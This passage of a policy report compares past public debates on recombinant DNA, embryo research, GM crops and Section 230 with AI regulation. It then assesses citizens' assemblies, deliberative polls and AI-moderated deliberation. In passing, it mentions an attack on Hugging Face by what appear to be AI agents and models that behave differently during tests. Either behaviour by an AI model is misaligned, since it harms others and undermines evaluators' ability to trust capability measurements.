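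The organisers of the Asilomar meeting largely confined it to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and human genetic engineering. Researchers warned the public about their own work and then decided among themselves when it was safe to continue. This was more than most professions do, but it was not a public debate as this report uses the term.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the biomedical research at American universities, turned the Asilomar approach into guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1, with ordinary precautions, to P4, with airlocks and sealed cabinets. Institutions that broke the guidelines could lose their grants, but companies without NIH money did not have to follow them.

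On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH issued its guidelines for recombinant DNA research, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for the work. Harvard biologists had been arguing about the plan, and a local newspaper had reported the dispute. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* describes residents crowding into City Hall and high school students opening the hearing by singing "This Land Is Your Land". The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, told the scientists that most people in the room were laypeople and asked them to "refrain from using the alphabet", according to MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976).

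Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that on 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories. The council also asked for a citizens' review board. Some people wanted the board to include supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens. In a letter of 6 August, the Cambridge City Manager (1976) rejected this because he expected the two sides to turn against each other. He appointed eight residents from outside the dispute, including a physician, a structural engineer and a philosopher of science.

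The council extended the moratorium while the board worked. In January 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines and some extra rules. Vellucci wanted another 90-day ban but got only 30 days, as Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually*. In February the council rejected his proposal for a complete ban and adopted the board's recommendations. Vellucci then voted for the ordinance, making the vote unanimous, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*.

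The Cambridge City Council (1977) required each institution to write a manual of its procedures, among other duties. GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) reports that the rules also covered privately funded work, so a city of about 100,000 people had filled a gap left by the federal government.

In about five months, eight citizens had learned enough to write rules that both Harvard and its strongest opponent, Vellucci, could accept. Vellucci may have been making the best of a defeat, so his vote is weak evidence that the board had changed his mind. The board also had to decide only how a laboratory should do the research, not whether anyone in the world should do it, which would have been a much larger question for one city.

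Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in this period. One of the main disputes was whether federal rules should displace stricter local ones like those in Cambridge, much as members now argue about preempting state AI laws. Many biologists, including some who had raised the alarm, lobbied against the bills. They said that a law would be hard to relax and that new experiments showed the risks were much smaller than they had feared. Senator Edward Kennedy stopped pushing his own bill in the autumn of 1977, and neither chamber passed any of the bills.

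The NIH began to loosen its guidelines in the following years, and the epidemic that people had feared did not occur. Congress therefore seems to have lost little by doing nothing, partly because many of the laboratories doing the work depended on NIH grants, which gave the agency power over them. If Congress fails to act on AI, it cannot rely on an agency in the same way. No federal agency has comparable power over frontier developers, which get most of their money from investors and customers.

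In 1980 Biogen, a Swiss-based company, announced plans to make recombinant DNA products in Cambridge. McKibben (1980) reported that the council revived the review board to consider manufacturing. Vellucci thought biotechnology could become "a giant industry", and it did. According to GBH, scientists credit the hearings with making Cambridge a global centre for biotechnology. Clear rules may well have reassured investors, but Harvard and MIT would have attracted biotechnology companies in any case. Comparing Cambridge with university cities that had no such rules would show how much the hearings contributed.

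### Embryo research in Britain, 1982–90

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. Doctors had fertilised the egg in a laboratory, and the same technique let researchers study human embryos that they would later destroy. In 1982 the British government asked a committee of 16 people, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend what the law should allow.

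In its 1984 report, the committee proposed that a statutory authority license research and that nobody keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body will form, appears at about that time. Before then, the embryo can still divide into twins. Three of the 16 members dissented because they opposed all research on embryos.

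Parliament came close to agreeing with the dissenters. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 to give a second reading, its approval in principle, to a bill by Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research. Opponents then used up the time available for the bill, and it lapsed. Two medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority that year, but no law regulated the research. Kenneth Clarke, the health secretary, later told MPs that researchers could lawfully try to clone a person.

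In 1990 the government introduced a bill covering embryo research, which Clarke called one of the most significant bills in 20 years, according to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament. Ministers took no collective position on the research and gave members a free vote, in which parties do not tell them how to vote. The bill contained two alternative clauses, one allowing research under licence and the other banning it. The House of Lords voted to allow research, by 234 votes to 80. Ministers then proposed amendments that would reverse that choice, including some that Clarke opposed, so that the Commons could make its own decision.

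MPs debated whether to ban embryo research for nearly seven hours on 23 April 1990, and Hansard shows them answering one another directly. Kenneth Clarke, the health secretary, first explained why people disagreed about the status of an early embryo, then set out what researchers hoped to learn about infertility, miscarriage, contraception and inherited disease. Ann Winterton, who supported a ban, asked whether doctors could still screen embryos for genetic disease if it passed. Clarke said they could continue treatment already developed. David Steel pointed out that, under a ban, parents could still abort a foetus with muscular dystrophy but researchers could not use much earlier embryos to help prevent the disease. Opponents of research argued that IVF could improve without it, and one of the last speakers replied that experience alone would bring only marginal gains.

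The Commons rejected the ban by 364 votes to 193. (The Christian Institute's *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote* gives 366 and 195, presumably because it counts the two tellers on each side.) The number voting for a ban had fallen by only 45 since 1985, while the number voting against it had risen by 298. Most of the difference came from members who had not voted on Powell's bill, and there had also been a general election in 1987. Five years of debate may have persuaded some of these members, and it gave supporters of research time to organise. Supporters could also point to a London team that had just announced the first pregnancies from embryos screened for inherited disease.

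MPs debated the bill under some pressure. According to Hansard, every MP had received a plastic model of a foetus in the post that morning. Members also used the bill to reopen the law on abortion. In the motion *Human Fertilisation And Embryology* (1990), some MPs had asked their colleagues not to do this because the arguments about late abortions were quite different. The next day's abortion debate nevertheless ran to 79,958 words and ten votes, according to Hansard's *New clause 4* (1990).

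The bill became law in November 1990, more than eight years after Warnock's committee began work, and the new licensing authority opened in 1991. Opponents had warned that researchers would seek to extend whatever Parliament allowed. They were partly right, because ministers widened the permitted purposes about ten years later with Parliament's approval, but the 14-day limit stayed. For roughly 25 years the limit barely restricted researchers, since nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for 14 days.

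### Genetically modified crops in Britain, 2003

Many British consumers rejected genetically modified (GM) food in the late 1990s, and supermarkets withdrew it. *The origins of the debate* links officials' concern about public trust to earlier failures, above all the epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease, when ministers assured people that beef was safe. The government agreed, on the advice of one of its own commissions, to hold a public debate before deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially.

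The GM Nation? debate took place in the summer of 2003. Ministers promised to take lay people's views into account along with those of their expert advisers, according to *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006). The debate's official aim, quoted in *Science policy and society* (Gaskell, 2004), was to inform the government about "the nature and spectrum of the public's views".

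More than 600 public meetings took place. The Open University reports that people submitted about 37,000 feedback forms, roughly one for every 1,600 people in the country. Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a form, so those who already felt strongly were more likely to take part. The organisers also set up ten small discussion groups that excluded people with much knowledge of the dispute or involvement in it. Each group met twice, and the organisers hoped to compare its members' views with those expressed at the open meetings.

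The forms and meetings suggested overwhelming hostility to GM crops. A team of independent researchers had spent a year evaluating the process, with access to the organisers' planning. They called it an important experiment but concluded that it had exaggerated the strength of the opposition, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). Part of the evidence was a survey of 1,363 people chosen to match the national population, whose results appear in Ipsos' *GM Food*:

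| View | Share |
|---|---|
| Opposed GM food | 36% |
| Supported GM food | 13% |
| Neither supported nor opposed it | 39% |
| Too little is known about long-term effects on health | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit people in developing countries | 56% |
| Bodies separate from government should regulate GM food | 79% |

The survey confirms the direction of the result but not its strength. Among people who took a side, opponents outnumbered supporters by nearly three to one, but a large group had not made up their minds, and many saw both dangers and benefits. This difference matters less if a debate is meant to collect reasons. A farmer's worry about GM pollen reaching her fields is just as relevant even if she was always going to attend the meeting. The organisers ran into trouble because people treated the forms as a measure of national opinion.

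Ministers decided whether to allow the crops without a vote in Parliament. Farmers had tested the crops in field trials, which found that the GM maize was better for wildlife than conventional maize, and that the GM beet and oilseed rape were worse than their conventional equivalents. In March 2004 ministers approved one variety of GM maize in principle, subject to conditions, and opposed growing the GM beet and rape. The decision matched the trial results for each crop, so the trials explain it better than the public debate does, though the debate may have encouraged ministers to attach conditions to the maize. The company that owned the maize soon gave up its plans to sell it in Britain.

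### The internet, 1995–96

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a libellous message a user had posted. Prodigy removed some offensive messages, and the court thought this made it responsible for the rest, as a newspaper is for its letters page. Four years earlier another court had ruled that CompuServe, which did not screen messages, was not liable in a similar case. Online services therefore had a reason not to remove anything.

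Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote an amendment to correct this. It bars treating an online service as the publisher of what its users write, and it protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The House adopted the amendment on 4 August 1995 by 420 votes to 4, and it became Section 230 of the Communications Act.

Section 230 passed as a small part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which mainly opened the telephone and cable markets to competition. The internet provision that people argued over was Senator James Exon's separate ban on sending indecent material to children. The final bill passed the House by 414 to 16 and the Senate by 91 to 5 on 1 February 1996, and President Clinton signed it a week later. The Supreme Court struck down Exon's ban in 1997, but Section 230 remained.

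Few voters could have followed the debate over Section 230 closely, because only about one American adult in seven was using the internet in 1995, and neither Google nor Facebook existed. Courts later read the law broadly, and it became one of the most important internet laws. It let small websites publish what their users wrote without paying lawyers to check every post. It has also made it hard for people to sue a service that leaves up a false accusation against them.

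Congress has narrowed Section 230 only once, in 2018, for cases of sex trafficking. Many Republicans think that platforms remove too much and many Democrats that they remove too little, so members who dislike the law cannot agree on a replacement. The near-unanimous vote of 1995 thus led to gridlock once the stakes were clear. A longer debate in 1995 might not have helped, since nobody in Congress could have foreseen the social networks of 2015. Setting a date to review the law would have been more useful.

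Like Section 230, the moratorium on state AI laws was a minor part of a large bill, but it met strong opposition before the Senate voted. Section 230 had not faced such opposition, partly because it solved an obvious problem and its harms were still hypothetical.

### Comparing the cases with AI

| Case | Who controlled the technology | Harm people could already see | Time to a decision | Foreign rivalry | Where a law could draw a line |
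|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | Government | Two destroyed cities | 12 months | Strong | Possession of certain materials |
| Recombinant DNA | Universities, then companies | None | 7 months in Cambridge; no federal law | Weak | Laboratory precautions |
| Embryo research | Clinics and universities | None that both sides accepted | 8 years | Weak | 14 days |
| GM crops | Companies | None proven in people | Under 2 years | Some, over trade | Each crop variety |
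| Internet | Companies and users | Libel and pornography | 7 months | Weak | Who wrote the material |
| Frontier AI | Companies | Agents' attack on Hugging Face | No federal law by early December 2026 | Strong | Computing power or abilities |

AI is often compared to atomic energy because both could kill enormous numbers of people. But the American government already owned the laboratories and the bombs in 1945, so Congress could choose between military and civilian control without taking anything from investors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the state a near-monopoly on atomic energy, which few people propose for AI. Frontier AI developers can hire lobbyists, support candidates and sue. In this respect AI is more like GM crops or the internet. However, the online services of 1995 were asking for protection from lawsuits, while AI safety laws would impose duties on companies.

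Visible harm can make a legislature act faster, but debate does not always require it. Cambridge acted on a danger that was still hypothetical, and British MPs disagreed about whether destroying an early embryo was a harm. Congress passed its atomic energy law less than a year after atomic bombs destroyed two cities. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it may do more to start a debate about AI than to produce a law.

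Britain's eight years of debate on embryo research would be far too long for AI. In December 2018, eight years before the end of the period covered here, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page. Britain could take its time partly because embryo research advanced slowly and researchers obeyed the voluntary authority. Virginia Bottomley, a health minister, told MPs that she knew of no research done without its approval. AI companies have made voluntary commitments too, but competition gives each company a reason to relax them. Cambridge found a better way to gain time, because its council stopped only the riskiest experiments and only while the board was working. Harvard's rivals elsewhere could continue, though, as Chinese developers could during an American pause on AI.

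Only the debate on atomic energy took place under strong international rivalry. Congress still held hearings and passed a law, which counts against the claim that a country in a technological race has no time for either. But the United States was the only country with the bomb in 1946, and it now has a close competitor in AI. Fear of the Soviet Union also helped turn a bill that encouraged free exchange of information into one that protected secrets. If the same happened with AI, Congress might pass a law that made it harder for independent researchers to check companies' claims.

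The 14-day limit is the easiest line in the table to apply. Parliament did not need to settle when a person begins to exist, and an inspector can tell from a laboratory's records alone whether it has broken the rule. A limit on the computing power used to train a model is also easy to measure, because a company can count the operations. But an embryo 14 days after fertilisation is at the same stage of development now as it was in 1990, whereas a model trained with 10^25 operations today can do more than one trained with that amount in 2023. Models trained with less computing power than the limit would eventually pose the dangers it was meant to prevent. A limit based on what a model can do would avoid this problem, but capabilities would be much harder to measure, especially if models behave differently during tests.

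The containment levels for recombinant DNA are a closer match for AI safeguards. Scientists estimated the danger of an experiment and chose precautions to match, much as frontier developers promise stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. The NIH could relax the levels as evidence came in, without waiting for Congress. As with AI, researchers raised the alarm themselves and then disagreed about whether they wanted a law. Recombinant DNA is probably the best of the five comparisons for the early stages of a debate, but it is a poor guide to what happens when a few rich companies control the technology, because most of the fear had passed by the time the biotechnology industry grew up.

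### Technologies that nobody debated

These cases are well known because people argued about them in public. Many technologies spread without such debate. Social media companies, for example, began using algorithms to choose what each person sees without any legislature voting on whether they should. Historians who look for famous debates will find few cases like this, so they may overestimate how often legislatures notice a technology in time.

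The same selection effect makes it hard to tell whether debate improves decisions. The review board in Cambridge looks wise because no dangerous organism escaped. If one had, people would remember the board's eight citizens as amateurs who let Harvard have its way, even if their evidence and reasoning had been identical. Places that allowed the research without a hearing also avoided disaster.

For a fairer test, researchers would choose technologies before checking whether anyone had debated them, then compare what happened to those that legislatures examined and those they ignored. The subjects that the Office of Technology Assessment studied between the 1970s and 1995 could make up part of the sample. But committee chairs requested most of those studies, presumably on subjects that already interested them, so researchers would also need a list of technologies from a source outside Congress,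 such as the scientific journals of the time.

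## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

In the GM Nation? debate, people with strong views were more likely to turn up, and in Cambridge a city official picked the members of the review board. Organisers of citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls try to avoid both problems by choosing participants by lot.

### The procedure

Organisers first invite many people at random. From those who accept, they draw a group that matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex, region and education. In 2024 Belgium sent 16,000 invitations to fill 60 places on a panel about AI (Agence Europe, 2024). Most people ignore such invitations, so the group may match the country in age and region but still contain too many people who are curious, trusting or free at weekends.

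Participants read a briefing that sets out arguments for and against each option. Ideally, people with opposing views have checked it for balance. Participants then discuss the options in small groups with a trained moderator, and each group agrees on questions to put to experts who disagree with one another.

A citizens' assembly usually ends with a vote on recommendations its members have written together. Participants in a deliberative poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, do not try to reach agreement. They fill in the same confidential questionnaire before and after the event, and often a control group that does not attend fills it in too.

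An assembly can propose a rule that its organisers never thought of, but some members may go along with the majority to be agreeable. A deliberative poll reduces the pressure to conform, and its control group shows how far opinions would have changed without the deliberation. However, the questionnaire records opinions only on the proposals it includes.

### America in One Room

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) used a deliberative poll called America in One Room to test whether discussion between Democrats and Republicans pushes them further apart. There are good reasons to expect such discussion to go badly, because people tend to look for faults in arguments they dislike and to accept the ones they like.

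In September 2019, 526 registered voters gathered in Dallas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, the environment, the economy, health care and foreign policy. All but three completed the event. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited the participants from its national panel, along with a control group of 844 who answered the same questions without being briefed or joining the discussions.

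Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans the other, and most members of each party who took a side agreed with their party's extreme. After the weekend, the parties had moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26, compared with the control group. Some of the changes were very large:

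| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return legally | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

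The parties did not converge on everything. The gap between their average ratings of a Green New Deal grew from 4.6 points to 5.0, although this could have been due to chance. In the original study, all 26 proposals showed significant depolarisation only among participants who had started at 0 or 10, a restriction that a later article in Persuasion, an online magazine, left out. People at the end of a scale can move in only one direction, so some of them would have moved towards the middle even without discussion. The control group allows for this, and the participants still moved significantly more than it did.

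Participants also came to dislike the other party less. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' average rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings hardly changed. Both parties' ratings were still cold, but the increases were large for a single weekend.

The briefings left out which party or candidate supported each proposal. This helps to explain why the results differ from those of the experiment by Druckman and his colleagues, in which people followed their own party when they read that the parties were polarised. Most people in Dallas must have known where the parties stood on immigration, but nobody kept reminding them. America in One Room is therefore good evidence that polarised voters can weigh arguments in a setting designed for it, but not evidence of how they would respond to the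 same arguments in a campaign advertisement.

AI should be an easier subject for a deliberative poll than immigration because voters disagree about it less, but there may also be less disagreement to reduce. In Dallas, the parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that were not extremely polarised.

### What lasted

The researchers surveyed both groups again in July 2020, ten months later. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants' views had moved much of the way back, and that the long-term effects on policy opinions seemed to "wash out" compared with the control group. The researchers do not think this matters for a public consultation, which is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable, but a legislature that waited a year to act could not assume that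 even the participants still agreed with the results.

The effect on voting was much more surprising. In October 2020 the control group favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points, close to the actual result, but the participants favoured him by 28.2 points. The researchers attribute this to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely, were more confident that their opinions were worth hearing, and were more likely to know which party controlled each chamber of Congress. The difference in voting was concentrated among people with moderate, slightly left-leaning views, who may have begun to vote in line with their policy views.

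It is hard to believe that one weekend could make a 24-point difference a year later, since votes usually change less easily than opinions. The researchers found that the two groups had started with similar views about people who strongly disagreed with them, and that dropouts did not explain the gap. But people willing to spend a weekend in Dallas may have differed from the control group in ways that nobody measured. According to Persuasion, a later project on climate and energy also affected participants' votes, this time in the 2022 midterms. It would be useful if researchers with no stake in the method tried to repeat these results.

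### Panels on how chatbots should behave

AI companies have mostly asked the public how their products should behave. In 2023, OpenAI invited proposals for "democratic" ways to decide when a chatbot should criticise public figures and how it should present disputed views. It said the experiments were not intended to be binding, at least for now. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, the political scientist Henry Farrell points out that such exercises leave out the questions most important to a company's profits, including who decides when to release a new model and who gets the money.

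Meta paid for a larger exercise, an online deliberative poll that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran in October 2023. About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should treat their users. Participants were generally willing to let a chatbot remember past conversations or seem human, as long as it told users what it was doing. Meta chose the subject and did not have to follow the results. It said it would consider them, but outsiders cannot easily trace a particular product change to the poll.

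Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, also from 2023, had a more visible effect. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles called a constitution. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a constitution that shared about half its ideas with the company's own, and trained a small experimental model on each. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than the other and performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

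Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution, but it later added one principle from the project, about respecting the rights of disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Participants therefore had a small effect on a real product. They voted on statements without discussing them, so the exercise was closer to a survey than to deliberation. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment, calls the project promising but at an early stage.

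### Panels on public policy

The Belgian panel of 2024 discussed what the European Union should do about AI. Belgium then held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, and its foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, organised the panel and chose the theme. The 60 members met over three weekends between February and April and wrote nine key messages. In the first, according to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), they said AI should assist people at work without replacing them.

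The citizens presented their messages to politicians and companies on 25 May, too late to affect the EU's AI Act, which ministers had given final approval four days earlier. An announcement from Press Club Brussels acknowledged that some gap remained between the citizens' concerns and the Act, particularly on deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment, but no institution had to explain the gap.

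Petit and Oleart (2026) are much more critical in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. They observed this panel and an earlier European Commission panel on virtual worlds, and concluded that both helped build support for policies that already suited large technology companies. They use "citizenwashing" to mean creating the appearance of public involvement without seriously considering what the public says. Members learned about AI partly from demonstrations that resembled a trade show, and the panels' conclusions largely matched EU plans to invest in the technology.

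Agreement with existing policy is weak evidence of manipulation, because informed citizens might have reached the same view on their own. The Belgian members' concerns about deepfakes and the environment suggest that the sponsors did not control everything they said. But people can criticise the details of a policy without anyone inviting them to question its purpose. A panel asked how Europe can benefit from AI is unlikely to spend much time on whether some kinds of AI should exist.

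Other exercises have had similarly weak links to lawmakers. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, ran a People's Panel on AI during the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (Davies, 2024) found that many of the Belgian messages matched the People's Panel's findings, and described Connected by Data's work on options for a global citizens' assembly on AI. In French-speaking Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center (2025), part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised an assembly with the University of Geneva that met for four full days, but neither university could make a government respond.

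In autumn 2025, the European Commission convened a panel to advise it on fairness between generations, and AI was one of the subjects that came up. In *Citizens deliver recommendations to foster fairness across generations*, the Commission wrote that it was "actively reviewing" the panel's 24 recommendations. This is a weaker commitment than a duty to accept each recommendation or explain why it was rejected.

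None of these exercises asked participants to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence. That question is very different from how a chatbot should behave. A company can change a chatbot's tone within weeks and at little cost, but if it followed a panel's advice to stop building superintelligence, it would give up expected profits while its competitors could continue. Governments would have to carry out a recommendation to stop, so a panel on the question would need a connection to a legislature.

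### AI as a moderator

Moderators, rooms and travel make these events expensive, and some researchers hope AI will let many more people take part. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published experiments with an AI mediator they called the Habermas Machine. Small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The AI drafted several statements that the whole group might endorse, predicted how each member would rank them and selected one. Members then criticised the selected statement, and the AI revised it.

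Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Their views also moved closer together, and the AI gave weight to minority criticisms in its revisions. But the human mediators were members of the public, so the comparison does not show that AI is better than a professional mediator. Participants also communicated through the mediator instead of talking to one another, so they would not have had the personal contact that Fishkin and his colleagues think reduced hostility in Dallas.

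People may also be reluctant to join a discussion that AI runs. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks such as summarising arguments and detecting disruption. They randomly attributed each task to a human or to AI. When a task was attributed to AI, interest in taking part was 0.30 points lower and ratings of the discussion's quality were 0.29 points lower, compared with average answers of about 4. These effects are small, at about 15% and 22% of a standard deviation.

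Respondents were reacting to a description and might have been happier after trying the system, as Tessler's participants were. But people decide whether to accept an invitation before they try the system. The penalty was largest among those who thought AI was risky and disappeared among enthusiasts. An AI-moderated assembly about AI could therefore lose some of the people whose objections it most needs to hear. Organisers could reduce this bias by selecting members partly on their existing attitudes to AI.

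Weinberg is hopeful that AI can help process public input at scale. He reports that Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a land-use dispute. But he warns that an AI summary can leave out unusual views or describe a real disagreement as consensus. For example, if 200 of 10,000 people worry about how a transit plan will affect one immigrant neighbourhood, their comments might be summarised under "community impact". He recommends letting participants correct draft summaries before officials see them.

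His larger concern is that public bodies lack the staff to check these systems and so depend on the companies that sell them. In a debate about AI, this dependence also creates a conflict of interest, because a frontier developer's model might be summarising the public's views on whether to restrict frontier developers. Human moderators cost more, but the expense seems worthwhile for an assembly of 100 people.

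### Authority and the duty to answer

Voters do not elect the members of a citizens' assembly, however well it is run. Cristina Lafont, a political philosopher whom Petit and Oleart quote, objects that assemblies require everyone else to defer blindly to a few people chosen by lot. Farrell adds that a representative group can tell us roughly what the public would think, but the public has not authorised it to act and cannot hold it to account. Assemblies usually disband before most people have heard of their conclusions.

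The objection that a citizens' assembly lacks authority is strong if the assembly makes the final decision on superintelligence, but much weaker if it only advises people who have that authority. Assemblies in British Columbia and Ireland made recommendations, and the public then decided by referendum. In 2004 about 160 citizens in British Columbia recommended a new voting system. Nearly 58% of voters supported it, short of the 60% the government required. In 2017 Ireland's assembly recommended legalising abortion. A parliamentary committee examined its report, as parliament had promised, and the following year 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

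Some parliaments have accepted a standing duty to respond to citizens' recommendations. In Ostbelgien, Belgium's small German-speaking region, parliament must debate an assembly's recommendations and give reasons if it rejects them. Brussels uses mixed committees of 45 citizens and 15 members of parliament, and parliament must report what it has done about their proposals. The first committee, in 2021, considered how the region should introduce 5G mobile networks. A duty to respond is compatible with representative democracy because parliament can still reject the recommendations.

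A promise from one politician is less reliable. President Emmanuel Macron said he would pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", but he rejected some, and his government weakened others.

A duty to respond does not stop sponsors from controlling the agenda. Ostbelgien deals with this by letting a permanent council of former assembly members choose the subjects. A company or ministry could fund an assembly on AI without choosing the question or the expert witnesses. Supporters and opponents of a ban on superintelligence could each select some of the witnesses, and assembly members could call others. Members could also be allowed to change the question if they thought the organisers had left out the most important option.

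Farrell and his co-author Hahrie Han, another political scientist, have a deeper objection. They argue that democracy depends on lasting groups, such as parties, unions and social movements, which learn to bargain with one another and can punish politicians who break promises. An assembly of strangers can do neither. American debates about how an algorithm should allocate donated kidneys are an example of the alternative. Doctors, patients and donors' families had different interests but had to keep dealing with one another, and after about ten years of argument they reached a compromise that most of them could accept.

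That process would be too slow for many decisions about AI, and organised groups do not represent everybody. A union can speak for its members but not for people who have yet to find a job. Farrell and Han accept that citizens' juries can play a supporting role, and Ireland's experience suggests how. Its citizens' assembly showed that a varied group of people could agree on a subject politicians had avoided, but campaigners, some of whom had worked on the issue for decades, still had to win the referendum.

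Congress could require the responsible committee to hold a public hearing on an assembly's recommendations within 90 days and say which it accepts. But each chamber can change or waive its own rules. Members would be more likely to comply if unions, companies, campaigners and constituents were waiting for an answer.
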